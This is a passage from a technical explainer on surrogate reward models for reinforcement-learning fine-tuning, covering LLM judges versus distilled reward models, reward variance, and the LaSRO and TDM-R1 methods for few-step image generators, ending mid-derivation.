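The fairest comparison is between the two summary results with the XS judge. When evaluators compared summaries from both models side by side, they preferred those from the model trained on direct scores 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation loses some of the judge's information, and that the reward model becomes outdated as the generator's answers change. But the judge also compared pairs of answers for the reward model and rated single answers for the direct scores, which may explain part of the difference.

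Distillation also couldn't save much computation per call in this experiment, because the judge and the reward model were both PaLM 2 XS. It can save more with a large judge, because the developer collects the judge's labels once and runs only the small reward model during training. PaLM 2 L agreed with human choices on summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for XS. Yet training with the L judge's distilled choices produced a win rate of 71%, slightly below the 74% from training with the XS judge's direct scores, although evaluators did not compare the two resulting models side by side.

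Judges that work in several steps are harder to use directly. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose judge assesses an output along several dimensions before placing it in one of three quality tiers. Running all these steps during reinforcement learning took a lot of computation, and the three tiers were a coarse signal for the policy gradient. The developers therefore trained a lighter reward model, initialised from the judge, to rank higher-tier outputs above lower-tier ones. This model took less computation to run and produced a continuous score.

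Later work has not settled on direct scoring either. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites experiments by Gunjal and colleagues in which direct ratings made a poor reward when the judge had no reference answer. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies one way that direct scoring can fail in GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. If a judge gives all of those answers the same score, the score can't change their ranking, however well the judge understands the task. The paper's own reward model avoids this by training on groups that contain a sound solution to a problem and altered versions of it, so it learns to distinguish between answers to the same problem.

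Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often such ties occur. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The reward was a weighted total over the criteria. In their example of a group of eight answers, six have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs have equal rewards, so the reward doesn't rank the answers in those pairs.

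Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false marks in all eight settings. Models trained with ratings also did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The gains were small, and another language model graded all the results. The largest gain with GPT-OSS-20B was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions. Its ratings led to slightly better models in most comparisons even though they agreed with the reference judgements less often than its true-or-false marks did.

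### Reuse, testing and reward variance

A separate reward model can serve more than one generator. For $K$ generators, direct training costs $KcN$ and surrogate training costs $cn+F+KsN$, which spreads the cost of the labels over all of them. Developers can also download a public reward model instead of collecting labels.

Developers can also test a separate reward model before any generator trains on it. They usually measure its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers in the same order as people or some other trusted source. They can test DPO's implicit reward the same way, but only after training the generator, because the reward and the generator are the same network.

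This benefit depends on accuracy predicting how well the reward model will work in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that it can be a poor guide. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. A policy gradient also depends on the distances between them, and mainly for answers that the generator often produces. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance,

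$$\mathrm{Var}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\tilde r(x,c)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(\tilde r(x,c)-\tilde r(x',c)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent samples for the same prompt. It is a property of the reward model and the generator together. It also differs from the variance of a gradient estimate discussed earlier, which developers want to be low.

Suppose a generator, when asked for four giraffes, usually draws three or four and occasionally draws none. Surrogate A ranks every pair of pictures correctly but gives three giraffes almost the same reward as four. Surrogate B ranks a picture with no giraffes above one with three.

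| Picture | Probability | Target reward | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four giraffes | 49.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three giraffes | 49.5% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0 |
| No giraffes | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.248 |
| Initial rise in target reward (A = 1) | | 18 | 1 | 71 |

The last row assumes the simplest possible generator, which has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each picture and sets $p_i$ in proportion to $e^{\theta_i}$. The policy gradient for that number is

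$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i\big(\tilde r_i-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Under surrogate A, the average is 0.985, so both common pictures have rewards within 0.015 of it and their probabilities barely move. Surrogate B separates them by a full point. Its mistake concerns a picture that the generator rarely draws, and at the start of training the target reward rises 71 times as fast as under A. It even rises about four times as fast as when the generator trains on the target reward itself.

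GRPO would reduce A's disadvantage, because it usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. With 24 samples per group, 79% of groups would contain no empty picture, and the division would enlarge the gap of 0.01 between three and four giraffes. But the division would also enlarge small errors in the surrogate's predictions, and it can't separate exact ties.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models trained with exact gradients. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the average initial variance to the power $-1/3$, with other properties of the problem held fixed. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this bound tenfold. The bound applies to the target reward as well as the surrogate, however accurate the surrogate is.

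They tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the target, so they could measure the target reward throughout. They fitted five surrogates to its rankings, varying the mix of training pairs from Pythia and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's rankings but compressed the differences between its scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances. The table shows three of the surrogates, the compressed version and the target.

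| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, all pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Surrogate, half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Surrogate, none from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, the target | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested the three surrogates only on UltraFeedback would choose the one trained without answers from Pythia, even though it has the lowest variance of the three and the lowest accuracy on Pythia's own answers. Across the six reward models, the increase in target reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. It correlated more strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. Six models is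 a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship.

In the first couple of passes of the Pythia experiments, training on a surrogate raised the target reward faster than training on the target itself. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in 2017, when robots trained on 1,400 artificial comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The advantage did not last in the Pythia experiments. With longer training on a surrogate, the target reward levelled off sooner than it did with training on the target, and it sometimes fell as the generator began to exploit the surrogate's errors.

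High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains did not carry over to the target. It also had the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, at 65.4 compared with 90.9 for the best. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, so a developer can't assume that a reward model that worked well with one generator will work well with the next.

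A developer can still test a reward model before training, but the test has to involve the generator. The developer can sample several of its answers to each training prompt and compute the reward variance without any new labels. Checking accuracy on the same answers does require labels, though far fewer than training on measured rewards would. Accuracy alone is enough for best-of-N sampling, a simpler use of a reward model in which the generator produces several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters in best-of-N sampling, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

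## LaSRO, a surrogate that supplies gradients to two-step generators

LaSRO's surrogate supplies a gradient to generators that make a picture in only two network calls. It doesn't reduce the number of measurements needed. Jia and colleagues developed it after finding that popular policy-gradient and preference methods barely improved such generators.

The main generator is a latent consistency model (LCM). Consistency distillation trains a student to jump from any point on the teacher's denoising path straight to its end. The loss penalises the student when it maps neighbouring points on one path to different endpoints. "Latent" means the model works on a compressed version of the picture. A 1024 by 1024 pixel colour picture contains 3,145,728 numbers, while its latent in the SDXL family of models, which includes this generator, contains 65,536. A separate network, the decoder, turns the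 finished latent into pixels.

The two-call sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$, estimates a clean latent $z_1$, mixes in fresh noise $\epsilon$ and estimates again:

$$z_1=f_\theta(x_T,c),\qquad x'=\alpha z_1+\sigma\epsilon,\qquad z_2=f_\theta(x',c).$$

The decoder then turns $z_2$ into the final image. It can also decode $z_1$, which gives the image the model would produce in one call.

### Why policy gradients struggle with two calls

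Jia and colleagues identify three obstacles: narrow exploration, a missing term in the objective and a very steep map from noise to image.

A sampler with 50 random steps makes 50 random choices per picture that a policy gradient can learn from, but the two-call sampler makes only one, the draw of $\epsilon$. With the same prompt and starting noise, it therefore produces a much narrower range of pictures than a longer sampler would. Changing the starting noise gives more varied pictures, but the generator's parameters don't affect that noise, so it contributes no term to the policy gradient. It also makes the gradient estimate noisier, because the update attributes a picture's score to $\epsilon$ even when the starting noise was responsible.

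The missing term comes from the second call. If both steps were random, the policy gradient would be

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(z_2,c)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x'\mid x_T,c)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_2\mid x',c)\big)\Big],$$

where $r(z_2,c)$ is the reward of the decoded picture. But the sampler adds no noise after its last call, so the second logarithm is undefined. Dropping it leaves

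$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(z_2,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x'\mid x_T,c)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(z_2,c)\,\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\Big(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\epsilon\Big].$$

This update can improve the first call's estimate, but it ignores how the second call turns the noisy latent into a picture. Suppose the first call outputs a number $a$, the sampler adds noise, and the second call adds $b$. Raising $a$ or $b$ by the same amount changes the final output equally, yet the shortened gradient for $b$ is always zero. Xiu and Li's exact gradient contains the term that should be there:

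$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x',c)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z r(z_2,c)\Big],\qquad x'\text{ held fixed}.$$

A surrogate can provide the reward gradient in this term.

In a two-step generator, each call has to cover a large part of the path from noise to image, so a small change in the noise $\epsilon$ can change the image a great deal. Jia and colleagues checked this on distilled models and found that the map from noise to image became less smooth as the number of calls fell. Nearby values of $\epsilon$ can therefore earn very different rewards, which gives the policy-gradient estimate a high variance.

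A surrogate solves only part of this last problem. It replaces the erratic reward values with a smoother reward that supplies a gradient, but it doesn't make the generator smoother. If training backpropagates through both calls, the gradient still has to pass through the steep second call.

### Scoring latents instead of pixels

LaSRO's surrogate takes latents as input. Jia and colleagues build it from the encoder of a pretrained latent diffusion model, the part that condenses a latent and its prompt into features, and add an output for the score. The encoder already captures much of how latents correspond to pictures, because the diffusion model learned to denoise them.

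A reward network that takes pixels as input would need more computation here because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, its gradient has to pass back through both the reward network and the decoder before it reaches the generator. Decoding takes even more computation for video because a clip contains many frames, so the paper trains a compact reward model on video latents. Developers can train that model once and freeze it, or keep updating it along with the generator.

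Latent scorers also suit the unfinished images inside a longer denoising chain. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* that vision-language models, the usual pixel-level scorers, handle noisy images poorly, whereas a diffusion model has seen every noise level in training. They therefore use a diffusion model as the scorer to choose between samples at individual denoising steps. They report that training ran 2.5 to 28 times as fast as with existing preference-optimisation methods.

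Labelling an unfinished latent is harder, because the target reward applies to finished pictures or videos. *LatSearch* (2026) uses a latent reward model to guide the search for better videos during generation. It scores the finished video on three dimensions of quality and assigns each intermediate latent a share of those rewards based on a similarity measure. It then trains the latent reward model with a regression loss and a preference loss. LaSRO doesn't have to infer labels this way, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both clean estimates that the decoder can turn into pictures for the target reward to score.

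Most latent scorers output a single number, with no sign of whether the prediction is reliable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, warn that unreliable predictions can push the generator in the wrong direction and lead to reward hacking. Their model, SURE, predicts a mean and a variance for each noisy latent and uses the variance to weight the feedback. It needs no human labels for uncertainty. Comparisons can carry this information, because if two rewards are independent and Gaussian, the probability that the first is higher is

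$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the means and variances and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 1 between the means, total variance of 1 gives a probability of 84%, and total variance of 9 gives 63%. Comparisons that often go against the predicted order therefore favour a larger variance. LaSRO has no such warning signal and relies on frequent refitting to keep its predictions accurate.

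### Training the surrogate and the generator

In the first stage, the generator makes latents for a set of prompts, and the decoder turns them into pictures. In each pair of latents, the one whose picture has the higher target reward wins. The surrogate $\tilde r_\phi(z,c)$ then learns to rank the latents in each pair using the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs include latents from both generator calls, because the surrogate must score both during fine-tuning.

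Fine-tuning then alternates between updating the generator through the fixed surrogate and updating the surrogate on freshly labelled pairs. The sampler draws the starting noise several times for each prompt, which gives much more varied pairs than redrawing $\epsilon$ alone. This variation only disturbs a policy gradient, but it helps the surrogate, which learns how good a latent is regardless of which random choice made two latents differ. The surrogate can also learn from off-policy data, meaning latents that the current generator would rarely produce.

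The generator's loss has three parts:

$$L(\theta)=\lambda\,L_{\text{LCM}}(\theta)+\lambda_1\,S\big[\tilde r_\phi(z_1,c)\big]+\lambda_2\,S\big[\tilde r_\phi(z_2,c)\big].$$

The coefficients $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the parts. The function $S$ tracks a moving average and an approximate maximum of the surrogate's output to make training more stable. Since training minimises the expression, $S$ has to fall as the predicted reward rises. Such rescaling is useful because a ranking loss doesn't tie the surrogate's output to the units of the target reward, and refitting may shift or stretch that output.

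$L_{\text{LCM}}$ is the original distillation loss, computed on a separate set of prompts and images. It takes the place of a KL anchor, but it measures whether the generator still behaves as a consistency model on those images, rather than how far the generator's own samples have moved. It can therefore preserve the generator's ability to jump to a clean image.

### How far the link to value-based methods holds

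Jia and colleagues attribute LaSRO's performance partly to its surrogate's similarity to a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which value-based reinforcement learning uses to choose an action $a$ in a state $s$. In LaSRO, the state is a noisy latent and its prompt, and the action is the clean latent that the generator produces.

The generator's update closely resembles one for continuous actions, the deterministic policy gradient:

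$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=f_\theta(s)}\Big].$$

Replacing $Q$ with the surrogate gives reward backpropagation for a single call. The update needs no random action or log-probability, so it works for the deterministic second call. The comparison also explains why the training pairs can be varied, since value-based methods commonly learn from off-policy data. Jia and colleagues argue that these methods do particularly well when there are few steps and each earns an immediate reward, because a learned value function reduces gradient noise.

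The similarity weakens at the first call. A full value function would score $z_1$ by the final picture it leads to, whereas LaSRO leaves out future reward. Suppose one $z_1$ scores 0.6 and leads to a final picture worth 1.0, while another scores 0.8 and leads to one worth 0.9. A user who sees only final pictures is better off with the first $z_1$, but LaSRO's reward on $z_1$ favours the second. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ controls how much this affects training, and the reward on $z_2$ favours the first $z_1$.

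The surrogate learns from rankings, so its outputs aren't true $Q$-values either. The comparison with value-based methods helps explain why LaSRO's update can work, but guarantees proved for those methods don't automatically apply to it.

### Results on three rewards

The main experiment uses ImageReward as the target reward, and none of the compared methods use its gradient. Jia and colleagues collected 873,000 prompts, kept 30,000 for testing and trained on the rest. They also tested on MJHQ-30K, a collection of prompts and reference images balanced across ten common categories. Its prompts are distributed differently from the training prompts, so results on it show whether the gains carry over.

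The comparison includes three other ways to train a two-step generator. RLCM adapts DDPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models, to consistency models. PSO adapts Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models. GORS-LCM repeatedly generates pictures, keeps the good ones and distils the generator on them. The table gives the average ImageReward on MJHQ-30K.

| Generator and training | One call | Two calls |
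|---|---|---|
| LCM before reward training | 0.609 | 0.781 |
| LCM with PSO | Not tabulated | 0.821 |
| LCM with RLCM | Not tabulated | 0.830 |
| LCM with GORS-LCM | Not tabulated | 0.836 |
| LCM with LaSRO | 0.946 | 0.998 |
| SDXL-Turbo before reward training | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| SDXL-Turbo with LaSRO | 0.904 | 0.957 |

LaSRO raised the two-call score by 0.217, almost four times the gain of the next best method. With one call, the LaSRO model scored higher than any other trained LCM did with two. The reward on $z_1$ probably helps the one-call score, because it trains the one-call image directly. The second call added 0.172 to the LCM's score before reward training and only 0.052 afterwards.

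SDXL-Turbo generates 512 by 512 pixel images and comes from adversarial distillation, in which a discriminator helps train the student. LaSRO improves it too, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on consistency distillation, although the gain of 0.118 with two calls is about half the LCM's.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an ImageReward gain of 0.217 means that the better of two images wins about 55% of comparisons. That is a modest preference for any one pair, though the gain is large compared with those of the other methods. The higher score may also partly reflect ImageReward's mistakes, and the results table has no second preference score or human comparison to show how much.

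Jia and colleagues tried to limit reward hacking by tuning every method with the help of visual inspection, then choosing each method's checkpoint by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of reference images. With this choice, a method that gained reward by ruining its images would not get credit for its highest ImageReward. But FID is a poor measure of whether an individual image matches its prompt. The reference images also came from MJHQ-30K, so they chose checkpoints using part of the same collection on which the table reports results.

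The other two experiments use rewards with no usable gradient. For attribute binding, a question-answering model checks whether each object in the prompt appears and has the right attribute. With the prompt "blue flowers and red leaves", a picture of blue flowers and green leaves would score 0.75, because three of the four answers would be yes. The experiment used about 3,000 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for pictures that combine several objects and attributes. For text alignment, Florence-2 writes a caption for the picture, and the metric BERTScore compares the caption with the prompt. The generator trained on 27,000 prompts from MJHQ-30K and was tested on another 3,000.

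Here RLCM and PSO trained unstably and did worse than GORS-LCM, so the detailed comparison includes only GORS-LCM and the original generator. LaSRO outperformed both on each reward. The results appear as training curves without final values, so the plot axes give only a rough idea of the differences. The attribute-binding axis is marked from 75% to 90%, but the text-alignment axis only from 0.545 to 0.560, so the text-alignment improvement, though consistent with the ImageReward result, was small in absolute terms.

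### Beating ImageReward's own gradient

Jia and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of LaSRO one at a time, with ImageReward as the target reward and MJHQ-30K as the test set. Every change lowered performance, though the paper again plots curves without stating final values.

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| CLIP or BLIP as the surrogate's backbone | Whether diffusion features in latent space help |
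| No refitting during fine-tuning | Whether the surrogate has to follow the generator |
| No reward on $z_1$ | Whether training the first call directly helps |
| A reward-training scheme from ordinary diffusion models | Whether training has to target one- and two-call outputs |
| ImageReward's gradient in place of the surrogate's | Whether the surrogate helps when the target is differentiable |

The last change has the most surprising result. ImageReward is a neural network, so its gradient is available, and the test also uses ImageReward to measure performance. Training with the surrogate still produced a higher ImageReward score, even though the surrogate only approximates ImageReward.

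An exact gradient can still be a poor guide, because it describes only infinitesimally small changes. Take the reward

$$r(x)=x+0.01\sin(500x).$$

The reward rises steadily apart from ripples of height 0.01, but its slope is $1+5\cos(500x)$, which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at 44% of points. A surrogate that learns from pairs separated by more than 0.02 learns only the upward trend, because the ripples can't reverse the order of such a pair. Its slope would be close to 1 everywhere, so its gradient would point in the right direction even though it predicts the reward slightly less accurately than the exact formula.

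Averaging over a batch would also make the exact gradient more accurate. Over widely spread samples, its mean is the correct value of 1, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A batch of 64 reduces the standard error to 0.44. Smoothing is therefore more useful when batches are small or the ripples affect many samples in the same way.

Jia and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this explanation. LaSRO remained fairly robust when they added noise to the ImageReward scores, which they think partly explains why it outperformed the true gradient. The surrogate can filter out such noise because fitting many comparisons averages out random errors in the scores. But they added the noise to the reward's values, and direct backpropagation depends on its gradient, so the test doesn't show that ImageReward's gradient contains noise of that kind.

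The decoder may also matter, because ImageReward's gradient passes through it to reach the generator, while the surrogate's gradient starts in latent space. The backbone test is consistent with this explanation. ImageReward is built on BLIP, an image-and-text network that reads pixels, and a surrogate built on BLIP did worse than one built on a diffusion model, although both learned from rankings. Fitting a second network to the scores was therefore not enough to match LaSRO. But the two backbones differ in both input space and pretrained features, so the test doesn't show which of these made the difference.

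Earlier work on reward-guided distillation found that gradients from pixel rewards also filled images with high-frequency noise. Jia and colleagues did not see this noise when they used ImageReward's gradient, which they attribute to training the generator after distillation instead of during it. The noise therefore can't explain the surrogate's advantage here.

Refitting gives the surrogate another advantage because it trains the surrogate to rank the pictures the generator currently makes. ImageReward stays fixed and may be less informative about small differences between those pictures. LaSRO did worse without refitting, and Luo and colleagues also found that an updated surrogate outperformed a frozen one. But refitting can't correct ImageReward's errors, because ImageReward still provides the labels.

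The comparison also counts generator updates, not total computing. LaSRO trains its surrogate before fine-tuning and keeps updating it during fine-tuning, whereas direct backpropagation trains no surrogate. With a fixed computing budget, a developer using direct backpropagation could use the saved computing for larger batches, which would reduce noise in the true gradient.

Later experiments were more favourable to direct gradients. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FewStepRL*, compared seven implementations of reward training on a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute, the methods that used that gradient worked best. Even ReFL, which simply backpropagates through the reward, was a strong baseline. Another method, DiffusionOPSD, takes a step of normalised size along the reward gradient and trains the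 generator to reproduce the resulting point. Normalising the step limits the effect of very large gradients without requiring a second reward network.

These experiments don't directly contradict LaSRO's result, because they compare reward gradients with methods that use only reward values, and none of the methods learns a surrogate reward. The generator and rewards also differ from LaSRO's. But the experiments make it harder to generalize from LaSRO's win over ImageReward's gradient. Lin and colleagues also found, in all three cases they tested, that a method designed for long sampling chains did worse on few-step generators when applied unchanged than when adapted to them. LaSRO's competitors, RLCM and PSO, were already such adaptations, but better ones might narrow its lead.

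## TDM-R1, a surrogate that scores every generation step

Luo and colleagues presented TDM-R1 at ICML in 2026 and use it to train four-call generators on rewards such as object counts and text accuracy. Its surrogate, a second diffusion model, scores the output of each network call by the picture it leads to, whereas LaSRO scores each output as if it were a finished picture.

### Scoring an unfinished picture

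The generator starts as a student from Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), a distillation method that Luo, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Few-Step Diffusion Models by Trajectory Distribution Matching*. The generator turns pure noise into an image in four calls, which produce three progressively cleaner samples, $x_{t_3}$, $x_{t_2}$ and $x_{t_1}$, and then the image $x_0$. A higher $t$ means more noise. TDM trains the student to match the teacher's distribution at each of these stages. The sampler adds no noise between calls, so the starting noise determines all four outputs.

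An object detector can count the giraffes in $x_0$, but it can't do much with $x_{t_3}$, which is still mostly noise. A sensible reward for an unfinished sample is the average reward of the images it could become:

$$r(x_t,c)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p(x_0\mid x_t,c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big].$$

Suppose a sampler with random steps would turn a noisy sample into a correct picture 70% of the time. The sample's reward is 0.7, but finishing it once gives either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging about 84 different endings would reduce the error to 0.05. A deterministic sampler has only one ending for each noisy sample, so a single measurement gives the exact reward.

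Luo and colleagues write that earlier methods introduced bias by giving every step the reward of the final image. But by their own formula, that reward is an unbiased estimate if the image came from continuing the same sampler. The estimate is noisy only if the sampler's path is random.

The reward is exact only for the current generator, because the next update may turn the same noisy sample into a different picture. All four outputs on a path receive the same reward, so it also doesn't show which call lost the fourth giraffe. The useful signal comes from comparing different paths at the same noise level. If some half-finished samples led to four giraffes and others to three, the surrogate can learn what distinguishes them before the picture is complete.

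In the earlier example, LaSRO undervalued a first output that scored 0.6 by itself but led to a final picture worth 1.0. TDM-R1 would give that output a reward of 1.0.

### A diffusion model as a reward

TDM-R1 derives the form of its surrogate from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $p^*=p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

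Replacing $p^*$ in this formula with any model $p_\phi$ defines a reward. DPO uses the generator as $p_\phi$, whereas TDM-R1 uses a separate diffusion model.

As with policy gradients for diffusion models, the calculation works one Gaussian denoising step at a time. The surrogate adds noise to a sample $x_{t_k}$ in small steps and compares how well the two models reverse each step:

$$\tilde r_\phi(x_{t_k},c)\approx\beta\sum_{t=t_k+1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right]+\beta\log Z(c),$$

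where $q$ is the noising process and $T$ is the highest noise level. The formula is approximate because it uses samples from the noising process instead of tracing the path that the model itself would have taken to reach $x_{t_k}$.

Both models use the same variance $\eta_t^2$ for a denoising step, so only their predicted means, $m_\phi$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$, differ. If $m$ is the mean of the correct step, each term in the sum becomes

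$$\frac{\|m-m_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|m-m_\phi\|^2}{2\eta_t^2}.$$

A sample thus gets a high reward when $p_\phi$ restores it from noise more accurately than the reference does. Suppose the reference has a squared error of 0.50 on each of two pictures, while $p_\phi$ has an error of 0.48 on the picture with four giraffes and 0.53 on the picture with three. The reference's error minus that of $p_\phi$ is then 0.02 and −0.03, and multiplying by 100 gives rewards of 2 and −3, apart from the shared constant $\beta\log Z(c)$.

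Because the surrogate is built from a diffusion model, which accepts inputs at every noise level, the same network can score all four outputs. The surrogate's reward also changes smoothly with the input, so it has a gradient.

### Learning from better and worse groups

Luo and colleagues train TDM-R1's surrogate with nearly the same loss as Direct Group Preference Optimization (DGPO), which compares a group of better samples with a group of worse ones, rather than comparing pairs of samples like the reward models described so far. Luo, Hu and Tang (2025) introduced DGPO in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* to train ordinary diffusion models end to end. DGPO places the generator itself in the log-ratio, so its loss updates the generator directly, while TDM-R1 uses the loss to update the surrogate.

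For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images, and the target reward scores them as $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The normalised advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Images with positive advantages form the better group $\mathcal G^+$ and the rest form the worse group $\mathcal G^-$. Each image's weight is $|A_i|$, so those furthest from the mean count most. The reward of a group is the weighted sum of its members' surrogate rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the two sums:

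$$P(\mathcal G^+\succ\mathcal G^-\mid c)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal G^+}|A_i|\,\tilde r_\phi(x_i,c)-\sum_{i\in\mathcal G^-}|A_i|\,\tilde r_\phi(x_i,c)\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i A_i\,\tilde r_\phi(x_i,c)\Big).$$

If four images have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful image has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.58. The better group has a total weight of 1.73, and the worse group has three weights of 0.58, which also add to 1.73.

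The equal totals matter because every surrogate reward contains the constant $\beta\log Z(c)$, and nobody can compute $Z(c)$. The better group contributes $1.73\,\beta\log Z(c)$ and the worse group subtracts the same amount, so the constant cancels. If every image had a weight of one, the difference would still contain $-2\beta\log Z(c)$. Advantages always add up to zero, so the cancellation works for any set of rewards. Ordinary DPO avoids the constant by comparing one image with one other image, but that comparison doesn't record how far apart their measured rewards were.

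The weights also depend on how common success is. If $n$ of $G$ images succeed on a pass-or-fail reward, each success has a weight of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$, and the successes and failures each have a total weight of $\sqrt{n(G-n)}$. In a group of 24, a single success has a weight of 4.8, and with twelve successes every image has a weight of 1.

### From the group likelihood to a usable loss

Maximising the likelihood means minimising $-\log\sigma(S_\phi)$, where $S_\phi=\sum_iA_i\tilde r_\phi(x_i,c)$. Its gradient is

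$$-\big(1-\sigma(S_\phi)\big)\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\phi\tilde r_\phi(x_i,c).$$

The update raises the surrogate reward for better samples and lowers it for worse ones. The factor in front shrinks as the surrogate learns to separate the groups. While $p_\phi$ is identical to the reference, $S_\phi$ is zero and the factor is 0.5. If the surrogate in the example gave the success a reward of 1 and the failures 0, the factor would fall to 0.15.

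Evaluating $S_\phi$ exactly would require running both diffusion models at every noise level for every image. TDM-R1 instead draws one level $t$ at random and multiplies its term by the number of levels, $T-t_k$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of the resulting losses is at least as large as the original loss, and training minimises this upper bound.

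The last step rewrites the log-ratio as a difference of KL divergences. Let $q_i$ be the correct denoising step for sample $i$, and define

$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_\phi)-\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The average log-ratio of $p_\phi$ to $p_{\text{ref}}$ is $-\Delta_i$, because a smaller divergence means a better prediction. The loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{surr}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta(T-t_k)\sum_iA_i\Delta_i\Big)\Big].$$

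The formula in the TDM-R1 paper is missing the minus sign in front of $\log\sigma$, both in the main text and in the last line of the appendix. The earlier lines of the appendix include it, as does the corresponding loss in the DGPO paper. The minus sign is needed because the formula is meant to be an upper bound on a loss that is never negative, and $\log\sigma$ is never positive. Minimising the formula without it would train the surrogate to prefer the worse group.

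### Training the generator

The generator tries to raise the surrogate reward after every call while staying close to the teacher:

$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_k\Big[-\tilde r_{\mathrm{sg}(\phi)}(x_{t_k},c)+\beta_g\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta,k}(x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_{\theta,k}(x_t)$ is the distribution of the generator's samples at stage $k$ after adding noise up to level $t$, and $\beta_g$ controls the penalty. Luo and colleagues set $\beta_g$ so that the reward's gradient is twice as large as the penalty's.

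TDM-R1's penalty compares distributions of samples, whereas Flow-GRPO and similar methods compare the trained model with the original at each point along a path. Luo and colleagues consider that pointwise constraint unnecessarily difficult because every point must stay consistent with the original model. Under TDM-R1's penalty, the same noise input may produce a new picture as long as the generator's pictures as a whole still resemble the teacher's.

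Using the fake score from distillation, the gradient is

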